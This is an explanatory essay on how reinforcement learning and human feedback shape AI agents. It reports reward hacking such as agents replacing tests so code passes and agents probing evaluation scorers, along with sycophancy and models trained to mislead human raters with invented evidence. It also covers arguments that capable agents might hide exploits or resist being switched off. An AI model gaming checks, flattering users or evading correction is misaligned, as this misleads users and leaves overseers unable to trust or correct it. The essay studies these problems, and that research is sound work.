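R1-Zero's starting score depended on human work. The underlying model had learned from web pages and e-books that contained a lot of mathematics and code, including examples of reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledges that this enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. People had also written the problems and supplied the correct answers. R1-Zero therefore shows that a model can learn to reason well without special demonstrations if it can draw on human knowledge.

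DeepSeek suspected that examples of human reasoning might limit a model. Its full R1 model still began with several thousand examples, written in a clear, conversational style, and then trained on automatic checks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated, describes the next stage, which used about 800,000 selected samples of reasoning and other text. A final round of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks with reward models. The table gives scores in per cent.

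| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the first examples | R1 after training on checks | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (maths) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |

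The fairest comparison is between R1-Zero and R1 after both had trained on verifiable rewards. R1, which had started with examples, was worse at maths and science but better at programming and following instructions. This gives DeepSeek's suspicion some support. However, R1 was also rewarded for keeping to one language, which lowered its performance slightly, so the examples may not account for the whole difference.

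DeepSeek added the language reward because R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of reasoning. A reward based on the final answer does not train a model to make its reasoning readable.

Newer models have since passed R1's scores, but developers still train on verifiable rewards and now use them for longer tasks. When DeepSeek published its 2025 paper, it had done little such training for software engineering because the checks took too long to run. In 2026, *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* described training on verifiable rewards as one of two common ways to train language-model agents.

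Formal mathematics allows stricter checks, because a program can verify every step of a proof. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, an account of an essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton, gives the example of DeepMind's AlphaProof. It learned briefly from human proofs, then generated more than 100 million further proof steps by itself and outperformed systems trained only on human data. As with the Minecraft videos, the system started from human examples and improved by trial and error.

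### When an agent can do without help

An agent is likely to reach human level without human help during training if a program can check success, attempts are safe and use few resources, and some attempts succeed by chance or because of earlier training. The table applies these conditions to the tasks above and to two harder cases.

| Task | Can a program check success? | Are attempts cheap and safe? | Where do the first successes come from? |
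|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes, from the rules | Yes | Self-play, where one side always wins |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Yes, from the score | Yes, in a simulator | A demonstration, or a search that restores saved games |
| Minecraft diamonds | Yes, from the items collected | Yes | Human recordings, or rewards for items along the way |
| Competition maths | Yes, if the answer is known | Yes | Earlier training on human text |
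| Inserting a memory card with a real robot | Yes, after people supply example images | No | Demonstrations and takeovers |
| Writing an essay | Not reliably | Yes | Earlier training on human text |

The missing condition suggests which kind of help to provide. If an agent never reaches a first success, a demonstration or an intermediate goal may be enough, and the agent can then continue without the person. If the agent can't make many attempts, recordings and human takeovers reduce the number it needs. If no program can check success, someone has to keep judging the results or train a reward model to judge them.

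### Robots

Ecoffet and colleagues also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The arm earned a reward only for putting the object on the right shelf. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, found no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found successful trajectories for every shelf, and the policies trained on them succeeded in 99% of trials.

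The arm needed no demonstrations, but the simulator could return it instantly to any earlier position, and the researchers chose which features of the scene the archive should record. A real robot that drops a cup can't restore the scene. It also has far fewer attempts to learn from. At one attempt every ten seconds, it would need about 20 months of continuous work to match the number R1-Zero made in training.

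Simulators can supply the missing practice if they are accurate enough. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that developers usually train robot policies in simulation before moving them to real machines. Building a good simulator also takes human work, and loose cloth, crowded kitchens and contact between objects are hard to reproduce.

Human help still makes a large difference when researchers train directly on real robots, though the need for it varies by task, even for one robot. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, the robot needed human takeovers to learn to insert a memory card reliably, but not to learn to flip an object in a pan. In 2026, *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* used operators' corrections to train humanoid robots for shops.

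These results don't show that robots will always need teachers. A robot could practise inside a world model like Dreamer 4's, and experience with other tasks could make its first attempts at a new one more successful. Both would reduce the help it needs with each new task, but it would still need recordings or experience to start from.

### Open-ended work

A language model can easily write a thousand essays, many of them decent, but no program can reliably pick out the best. DeepSeek says that dependable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing. To avoid reward hacking, it used only rule-based rewards for reasoning.

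R1's training had no automatic check for answers to general requests, so it used reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used them only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because longer training on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking. For tasks with no reliable signal, it used human annotation to create examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. R1's score on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general requests, rose from 62.1% to 87.6% during the final round. Earlier training on automatic checks had raised it by less than 6 points.

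Much open-ended work has parts that a program can check, such as whether code runs, whether the figures in a report add up, or whether a booking went through. Training on these checks should improve those parts, but code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain, and a report with correct figures may answer the wrong question. An agent still needs more human judgment when a program can check less of what people want from the work.

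Even when the checks are good, someone has to choose them. In *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, Taylor (2023) argues that people are part of all reinforcement learning because they decide which problem to solve, what the agent can observe and do, what earns a reward, and whether the trained agent is fit to use. Taylor cites a simulated boat that kept looping to collect rewards instead of completing its task.

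## When does an agent need people to match human values?

Someone has to choose what a program checks, and usually leaves something out. Suppose the household robot has ten minutes to clear up after a party and gets a reward of 1 for each unbroken plate it puts in the dishwasher. Working carefully, it takes 30 seconds per plate and loads 20. If it hurries, it takes 20 seconds per plate and handles 30, but breaks three, leaving 27. Training will therefore teach it to hurry. A penalty of 1 per broken plate lowers the hurried total to 24, still more than 20. Careful work scores higher only if the penalty exceeds about 2.33, and the robot can't work out for itself whether its owner minds a broken plate that much.

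As with the rug, more practice won't help. The argument that the robot needs people has five steps:

1. Training makes an agent good at what its reward measures.
2. Where the reward doesn't measure some part of the agent's conduct, the agent does whatever scores best.
3. For most real tasks, nobody can write down everything people care about.
4. The agent's environment doesn't supply what the written reward leaves out.
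5. That information must therefore come from people.

A chess program hardly needs people to help it match human values, because they want it to win and want almost nothing else from it. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, often gives up pieces for a better position, and people don't mind because the pieces matter only for the result. The program also can't cheat, because it can make only legal moves. A chess program does need people's help once they want more than a win. For example, a parent who wants a program to teach a six-year-old chess doesn't want it to win every game quickly.

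### When an agent learns the wrong goal

Training doesn't always make an agent good at earning its reward. The agent may never find a first success, or it may learn to pursue something that happened to accompany the reward in training. For example, if every white object on the table during training was a plate, a robot rewarded for loading plates into a dishwasher may learn to load white objects, and later load a paper napkin. Researchers call this second failure *goal misgeneralisation*.

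Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that many agents judge a plan by their learned estimate of its value and receive the real reward only after they act. Training fits the estimate to familiar situations, so it may be wrong in new ones. His clearest example is the many people who refuse an addictive drug that their brains would find rewarding, because they have learned to think of taking it as bad.

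An agent that puts a napkin in the dishwasher does little harm, and it soon corrects its estimate when the expected reward doesn't come. But if the agent has done something irreversible, the correction comes too late. So even a complete reward function wouldn't guarantee good conduct. The agent would also need training situations that separate what people want from what usually comes with it.

Training an agent to score well doesn't determine behavior that has no effect on the score. If the robot already hums when training starts, and the humming doesn't slow its work, it will probably keep humming. Training does change behavior that the reward doesn't measure when that behavior affects the score, even slightly. R1-Zero's habit of mixing English and Chinese may be an example, since discouraging it in R1 slightly lowered performance.

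### Reward hacking

A boat that loops for points, like the one Taylor cites, is the standard example of reward hacking. In the racing game CoastRunners, an agent earned a high score by spinning in circles instead of following the course. Its designers wanted it to race, but they rewarded it for points. As with the robot that paced for praise, looping earned more reward than finishing. Byrnes suggests rewarding the boat for passing markers along the course or removing the objects that drew it off course, and either repair is easy once somebody has seen the boat spinning.

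Reward hacking is harder to notice in an agent that writes software. If the reward is 1 when the code passes its tests, the agent can get it by fixing the code or by replacing the tests with ones that always pass. The formula DeepSeek used gives a single passing attempt in a group of 16 an advantage of 3.87, whether the agent fixed the code or replaced the tests. If four of the 16 pass, each passing attempt gets less than half that advantage, so training strongly reinforces a rare trick that works on a hard problem.

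Harder tasks also make cheating a larger share of successes. Suppose an agent solves 20% of its tasks honestly and cheats successfully on another 2%. One success in 11 is a cheat. If harder tasks reduce honest solutions to 2% and the cheating rate stays the same, half the successes are cheats. If the tasks are impossible to solve honestly, every success is a cheat.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents cheated in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks requiring eight hours or more, according to a summary of its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). Some agents searched for hidden test cases, for example. The figure covers only successful runs on hard evaluation tasks, so it doesn't show how often agents cheat in everyday work.

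It doesn't directly show reward hacking in training either. In *Steve Byrnes’s Shortform*, Byrnes defines reward hacking as getting a high reward in ways that whoever set up the reward didn't want. He points out that a model in everyday use no longer receives a training reward, so its cheating there doesn't prove that cheating was rewarded during training. The same applies to an evaluation that doesn't train the model. The summary of METR's report attributes the cheating to training that rewards outcomes instead of honest effort. This is plausible, but confirming it would require examining the training runs.

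The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their evaluation's scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Why a written reward leaves things out

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) cite earlier researchers who remarked how hard it is to decide how much to penalize an agent for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Their experiment shows that choosing rewards can be difficult even in a tiny world. A simulated agent had to cross a four-by-three grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another, and it slipped sideways on 35% of moves. The usual reward for this problem is +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire.

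Abel and colleagues wanted the agent to be extremely cautious. Beside the fire, it was supposed to move only in safe directions and make progress only when it happened to slip the right way. Agents trained on the usual reward only came close to this behaviour, because slightly different behaviour earns the most under that reward. Agents quickly learned the desired behaviour when the reward was calculated from it. Even on a grid with only one danger, the two obvious numbers in the usual reward didn't capture how much caution the designers wanted.

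Many more things matter in a home. If ten things matter and each adds to the reward separately, the designer needs ten numbers. But what people want often depends on a combination of things. Noise may matter only when the baby is asleep, and speed only when guests are waiting. If any combination of ten yes-or-no conditions can matter, there are 1,024 cases to consider.

A reward doesn't have to be exact. Any penalty above 2.33 per plate makes the robot work carefully, so its owner doesn't have to choose between 3 and 30. A robot that treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, as in inverse reward design, can also be cautious about things the designer never mentioned. Some jobs are nearly as self-contained as chess. A machine that sorts parcels inside a locked cage, for example, has few ways to upset anybody. How hard it is to write everything down therefore depends on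 how many different things the agent can do and how many of them affect people.

### What the environment can and can't teach

The robot can learn from dropping a plate that plates break, and it can learn to predict that its owner will frown. But this knowledge won't make it avoid breaking plates unless its reward or earlier training already gives it a reason to. Byrnes gives the example of someone watching a man queue for ice cream. The observer learns what the man wants and how to get it, but has no reason to join the queue unless they already want ice cream or want to do as others do.

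Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* that the reward function is "arbitrary". In chess, the reward is for winning, and for a squirrel it may be for getting nuts. He said animals are generally rewarded for avoiding pain and gaining pleasure. Animals inherit these rewards from evolution, whereas a designer chooses an artificial agent's reward. The environment then determines which actions earn that reward.

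People are part of an agent's environment, so the agent can learn about their values from it. It can ask its owner about the plates, watch which ones they wash by hand, or infer from an unbroken vase that everyone has been walking round it. The claim that the environment doesn't supply people's values is true only if the environment contains no people and no traces of them.

Sutton wants agents to learn mainly from their own experience. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, he argues that artificially generated data can't show him what the people in front of him are thinking. He was explaining why agents have to keep learning after their initial training, but the remark also supports the argument for human input, because an agent can practise in a simulator a billion times without finding out whether its owner would prefer a late dinner or a broken plate.

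### A human source, but not always feedback

The argument so far shows that information about human values has to come from people at some point, but not that people must give feedback throughout training, or at all. For example, a language model is trained on text containing many complaints about broken crockery before anyone rates its answers. Byrnes, who is generally pessimistic, accepts that the kind manner of today's chatbots is some evidence that they aren't hiding indifference, because they learn much of their behaviour from human writing.

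People can also supply the information as a rule ("never carry more than four plates") or through the robot's design, such as a limit on its arm speed. Both work before the robot has made a mistake. They are most useful when people can foresee the problem and agree about it.

Feedback during training or use becomes more important when nobody could have foreseen the problem. A robot that has just learned to stack plates can drop ten at once, a mistake it never made when it was clumsier. Preferences also differ between households and change over time. Sutton told Patel that an agent must learn on the job about the particular people it works with, because nobody can build in all of that knowledge beforehand.

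An agent therefore needs less feedback when text, rules and design have already conveyed more about human values. Whether the feedback accurately reflects those values is a separate question.

### Goals that no standard reward can express

Even a person who knows exactly what they want may be unable to express it as a reward. Abel and colleagues proved this for the standard kind of reward function, called *Markov*, which assigns a number to what the agent does now, regardless of how it got there.

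Suppose the robot goes through the kitchen and then the hall every evening, leaving the lamp in each room on or off. The owner wants exactly one lamp on and doesn't care which. The robot's state is only the room it is in, so in the hall, neither its policy nor its reward can depend on what it did in the kitchen. Let a and b be the rewards for leaving the kitchen lamp on and off, and c and d the rewards for leaving the hall lamp on and off, with any discount included.

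| Kitchen lamp | Hall lamp | Return | Does the owner want this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | a + d | Yes |
| Off | On | b + c | Yes |
| On | On | a + c | No |
| Off | Off | b + d | No |

The returns from the two evenings the owner wants add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the returns from the two the owner doesn't want. If both good evenings earned more than both bad ones, the first sum would be larger. The sums are always equal, so no choice of numbers can work.

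The example is based on one by Abel and colleagues, who also describe a robot on a grid that may travel in any of four directions, as long as it always travels in the same one. They considered goals stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each type, they proved that no Markov reward can express some goals in some environments. Letting the designer choose the discount factor as well doesn't always help.

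They also found efficient methods that determine whether a matching reward exists and construct one if it does. They tested these methods on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tested, some sets had no matching reward. Sets of very different policies were the hardest to express. Goals with no matching reward therefore arise beyond a few contrived examples, although random sets of policies may not resemble what people want.

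A reward may also work in one home and fail in another. The paper proves that a goal can have a matching reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

Learning the reward from people doesn't remove the limit if the reward model has the same form. Suppose the owner compares each good evening with each bad one equally often and always chooses the good one. Because the good evenings' returns add up to the same total as the bad evenings' returns, the Bradley–Terry model fits these choices best when all four evenings have the same return. It then gives each choice a probability of 50%, however many such comparisons the owner makes.

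The problem is often less serious in practice than this suggests. If the designer doesn't need the robot to treat both good evenings as equally acceptable, they can reward it for leaving the kitchen lamp on and the hall lamp off, and it will do something the owner accepts. Adding the kitchen lamp to the robot's state also solves the problem, because the reward in the hall can then depend on both lamps. A chatbot's reward model can avoid this problem within an answer because it scores the whole answer at once.

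Remembering everything soon requires a lot of computation, however. With 20 rooms and one lamp in each, there are 1,048,576 combinations. Abel and colleagues' proof shows that collecting more feedback doesn't help when the reward model leaves out the part of the past that people care about. Because the proof is about rewards without memory, it doesn't show that no reward function can capture human values.

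### Silver and Sutton's proposal

Even if people have to say what they want, an agent might do most of its learning without them. Silver and Sutton (2025) propose a way to do this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They object to training in which an expert judges an agent's action before seeing its consequences, because the agent then can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer *grounded rewards*, which measure an action's consequences, such as a student's exam marks or the strength of a new material. A person's report of the result can also be grounded. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can judge it better than an expert who has only read the recipe.

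A single measurement would make a poor goal for a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton suggest letting the user guide the choice of measurements. If the user asked to get fitter, for example, a neural network would combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked into a reward. The agent would learn to increase that reward by itself. Feedback from a dissatisfied user would change how the network combined the measurements.

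For example, suppose the reward starts as 1 for every thousand steps and 1 for every hour of sleep. A plan with 20,000 steps and five hours of sleep scores 25, while one with 10,000 steps and eight hours scores 18. The agent recommends the first plan, and the user complains of exhaustion. If the complaint leads the network to raise the reward for an hour of sleep to 4, the plans score 40 and 42, and the agent recommends the second plan instead. The agent then uses the new reward whenever it learns from the tracker's data.

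Under the proposal, people must therefore still define the goal, but they give much less feedback than if they had to judge every action. Silver and Sutton argue that the approach could also make agents safer, because people could correct a badly chosen reward before it did serious damage. They compare such corrections to how people revise the goals they set each other when somebody exploits a loophole. They acknowledge that the approach doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act independently for long periods.

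### Would user feedback correct the reward?

Byrnes agrees that powerful agents will probably learn mainly from experience, but thinks this proposal would make them dangerous. His main objection is that the agent can exploit every measurement the network might choose. In the fitness example, it could attach the step counter to a paint shaker. If the shaker records 100,000 steps, it earns more than a real walk of 10,000 for any positive reward per step. Changing the weights doesn't help unless the network stops counting steps, and the agent can then look for a way to exploit whatever measurement replaces them.

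The user would presumably notice the paint shaker and complain. Byrnes replies that feedback is another measurement. If the agent's reward depends on the user's satisfaction, the agent could get more reward by pressuring the user into giving good ratings. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggested that the system could watch for signs of distress, but the same problem arises there. Silver also said that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making such a system safe would need an enormous amount of research.

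Byrnes accepts that developers can usually fix today's agents by watching them, switching them off and changing the reward. He expects this to stop working once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction. An agent planning to keep its step counter on the shaker would then have a reason to hide what it was doing, and a more capable one might make itself hard to switch off. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether people will notice a bad reward while they can still change it.

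One could reply that an agent can't pressure anyone while it is still weak, so early feedback could teach it not to try. But if people punish only the attempts they notice, the same feedback could teach the agent either to leave people alone or to avoid being noticed. No experiment has settled which of these a highly capable agent would learn. Silver and Sutton's essay is a sketch without an experiment, and Byrnes is writing about agents that don't yet exist. He predicts they would be indifferent to people "in the absence of yet-to-be-invented techniques," but his examples support only a much weaker claim, that letting users adjust a reward doesn't automatically protect it from reward hacking.

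Shorter-term goals might reduce the danger. An agent that has to improve someone's fitness over the next hour has little reason to plan years ahead. Byrnes thinks such goals would also remove the long-term planning that makes Silver and Sutton's agents attractive. He notes that Silver and Sutton see strategies people can't understand as a source of new discoveries, whereas the MONA paper, which describes a safety method from Google DeepMind, treats them as a risk.

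Sutton, who replied to Byrnes on X, has also publicly questioned whether matching human values should be the aim. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he argued at a 2023 event that it may one day be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced agents autonomy. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that two years later he recommended "decentralized cooperation" over a common purpose. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* describes such cooperation as people or machines pursuing different goals to their mutual benefit.

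Cooperation of this kind doesn't require an agent to share its owner's values. The household robot could look after the plates because it loses something when they break, much as a hired cleaner might. But if it cooperates only for its own benefit, it has no reason to continue when breaking the agreement would benefit it more. Byrnes raises this problem in his essay and argues that agents would have to care about people for their own sake. He thinks a reward that produces such an agent probably exists, but says that no one, including him, knows how to write it.

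## Does human feedback convey what people value?

Since nobody knows how to write a reward that makes an agent care about people, developers try to learn one from people's feedback. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they plan to wash a wool rug in boiling water. One answer praises the idea and another says bluntly that the rug will shrink. A rater who knows nothing about wool may choose the praise by mistake. A chatbot trained on many such choices may learn to exploit the mistake by praising bad plans, or defending them so well that careful raters approve too. Even a rater who knows that the rug will shrink may choose the praise because they enjoy it, although on reflection they would want the truth. Their choice accurately reflects their preference, but not what they value.

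### How training amplifies a small bias

Suppose raters compare the two answers many times and choose the flattering one 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for this with a reward gap of

log(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20

Under the usual penalised objective, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ is the weight of the drift penalty. With a reward gap of 0.20 and λ at 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer over the blunt one by about 55. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, the trained chatbot would flatter 98% of the time.

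With λ at 1, the model would flatter 55% of the time, exactly as often as the raters chose flattery. With λ at 0.2, it would flatter 73% of the time, because a lower λ means stronger training on the same choices. If 45% of raters had chosen flattery instead of 55%, training with λ at 0.05 would have cut the model's rate of flattery to 2%. The result also depends on the starting model. If it flattered only 1% of the time, training with λ at 0.05 on the original 55% preference would raise this to 36%.

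A real chatbot can agree with a user's false belief in many ways, and some earn more reward than others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training makes such agreement more common exactly when the average of exp(r/λ) is higher among the starting model's agreeing answers than among its correcting ones. This average gives the highest-reward answers extra weight, especially when λ is small. Suppose half of the starting model's answers agree and half correct the user. Every correcting answer has a reward of 0, while 99% of agreeing answers have −0.1 and the other 1% have 1. Agreeing earns less on average, and with λ at 1 training reduces it from 50% to 48% of answers. With λ at 0.2, training raises it to 68%.

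Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user who suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write N answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called *best-of-N*. As N grew, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward favoured it and less common on the others.

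These reward models favoured correction on most questions, but a developer who trains on all the questions will still strengthen flattery on a large minority of them. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to prevent this. In the two-answer example, the right penalty is 0.20, which keeps flattery at 50%. They prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The penalty also requires a program that recognises when an answer endorses a user's false belief, and the chatbot might learn to exploit that program's errors as well.

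### Flattery in language models

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) defines sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. The researchers tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem even though they could name the right poet when asked. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. One assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked whether it was sure.

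These tests don't show why the assistants behaved as they did. Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons that people had made to train Anthropic's models. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers for 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but a bias of that size is enough for the amplification described above.

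The researchers next collected 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model behind Claude 2, trained on a mixture of human and AI judgments, scored a persuasive endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also preferred the explained correction overall, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding, because each endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts and the workers couldn't look anything up.

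Optimising for the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N selection reduced two of the three forms measured. Reinforcement learning made the model give more biased praise and repeat users' mistakes more often, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

Newer evidence also suggests that sycophancy has more than one source. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved versions of open models from five families, taken at different stages of training. Every model with training beyond text prediction showed a tendency to abandon a stated answer when the user objected, which was largely absent from models trained only to predict text. When the objection named an alternative, most of the models with further training gave up firmly held answers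 as often as loosely held ones. That training included imitation of example answers as well as preference training, so this finding doesn't show that people's comparisons alone cause the behavior.

A model is sometimes right to change its answer, since the user may have information the model lacks. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy doesn't measure how people perceive the answers. Researchers can count how often a model abandons a correct answer, but they have to ask people whether a warm reply to a bad poem is flattering or just polite.

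### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew shows how this problem can get past a company's checks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI also rewarded qualities such as correctness and safety, but it believes the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

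Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results, and it gave the results more weight. It rolled out the model on 24 and 25 April. By 27 April it had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

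The user test couldn't expose the problem because it measured the same kind of approval that the training had raised. OpenAI admitted in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in Willison, 2025). A person may enjoy flattery in one conversation and, a month later, regret a decision it encouraged. OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change in the model's behavior came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company still considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

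### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model can also make errors that no rater made, because it has to estimate the reward of answers unlike any it was trained on. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training goes too far in maximizing these estimates. They needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these pairs to train smaller reward models, then trained language models to score well on the smaller models.

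The smaller model's score kept rising, but the score from the large "gold" model rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the gain in the gold score followed the formula

gain = d(a − b·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gain is 0.75 at a distance of 1, reaches its maximum of 1 at a distance of 2, and is back to zero at 4. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces d inside the brackets, so the decline is slower.

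Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than chance. A penalty for drifting from the starting model had only the same effect as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that almost the same formula fits the decline in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. That study used GPT-4 to judge quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect.

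In this experiment the gold model is right by definition, so the decline measures only how badly the smaller models copied it. Real raters in its place could look at the new answers and mark them down, which is one reason to collect comparisons throughout training. This doesn't help if the raters approve of the bad answers.

### Convincing raters of wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could teach models to mislead people. It used two tasks with known answers: two-choice questions about a long story, and programming problems. For the story questions, one reward model was trained on judgments about this task and another on general chatbot comparisons. For the programming problems, programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled the checks people wrote themselves.

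They then had 35 people judge the answers about stories within 3 minutes each, and 10 students judge the programs within 10 minutes. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training. Training barely improved correctness on either task, but people approved more answers and made more mistakes in judging them. The third column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

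| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after | Mistaken judgments overall, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The trained model supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics, and its arguments were more consistent than before training. Its faulty programs were harder to read and passed the few tests that people wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for actually being correct, it was correct more often and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

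However, the experiment had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the experiment's code and found that it had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models never saw the stories. When a model can't find the right answer and its reward depends only on how its argument sounds, it can only learn to sound right. The code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

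When Chandna and colleagues used full stories, a newer language model and some smaller changes, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They reran only this setting and didn't repeat the human study. The original results therefore show that people can become worse judges when a model trains on a reward that can't detect the truth, but they don't show that ordinary preference training usually has this effect.

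Current models are capable of misleading people, whether or not training teaches them to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, using models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models' written arguments changed people's views on British policy by 4.6 percentage points more than those of 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. After another eight hours of coaching, 43 of them were still 4.1 points behind. In a test with real money, a model raised charity donations by 21.3 pence for every £1 that people could give, while professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

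The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing false claims, since the share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the speaker had lied.

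Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to persuade, so their study doesn't show that chatbots manipulate the people who rate them. The persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 when the researchers asked again, typically 10 months later. But raters usually judge an answer right after reading it, when persuasion is strongest, and a long answer full of confident claims is hard to check in a few minutes.

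### Can behaviour reveal what people value?

Even a complete record of raters' choices doesn't show how many of them were mistakes. If raters choose a flattering answer over an accurate one 55% of the time, they may value comfort slightly more than accuracy, or they may value accuracy but often fail to recognise it. Training on these choices would produce the same reward model either way, but an agent meant to help the raters should flatter them only in the first case.

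Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which represents how the person turns wants into behaviour, mistakes included. Together they produce the policy π that an observer sees:

p(R) = π

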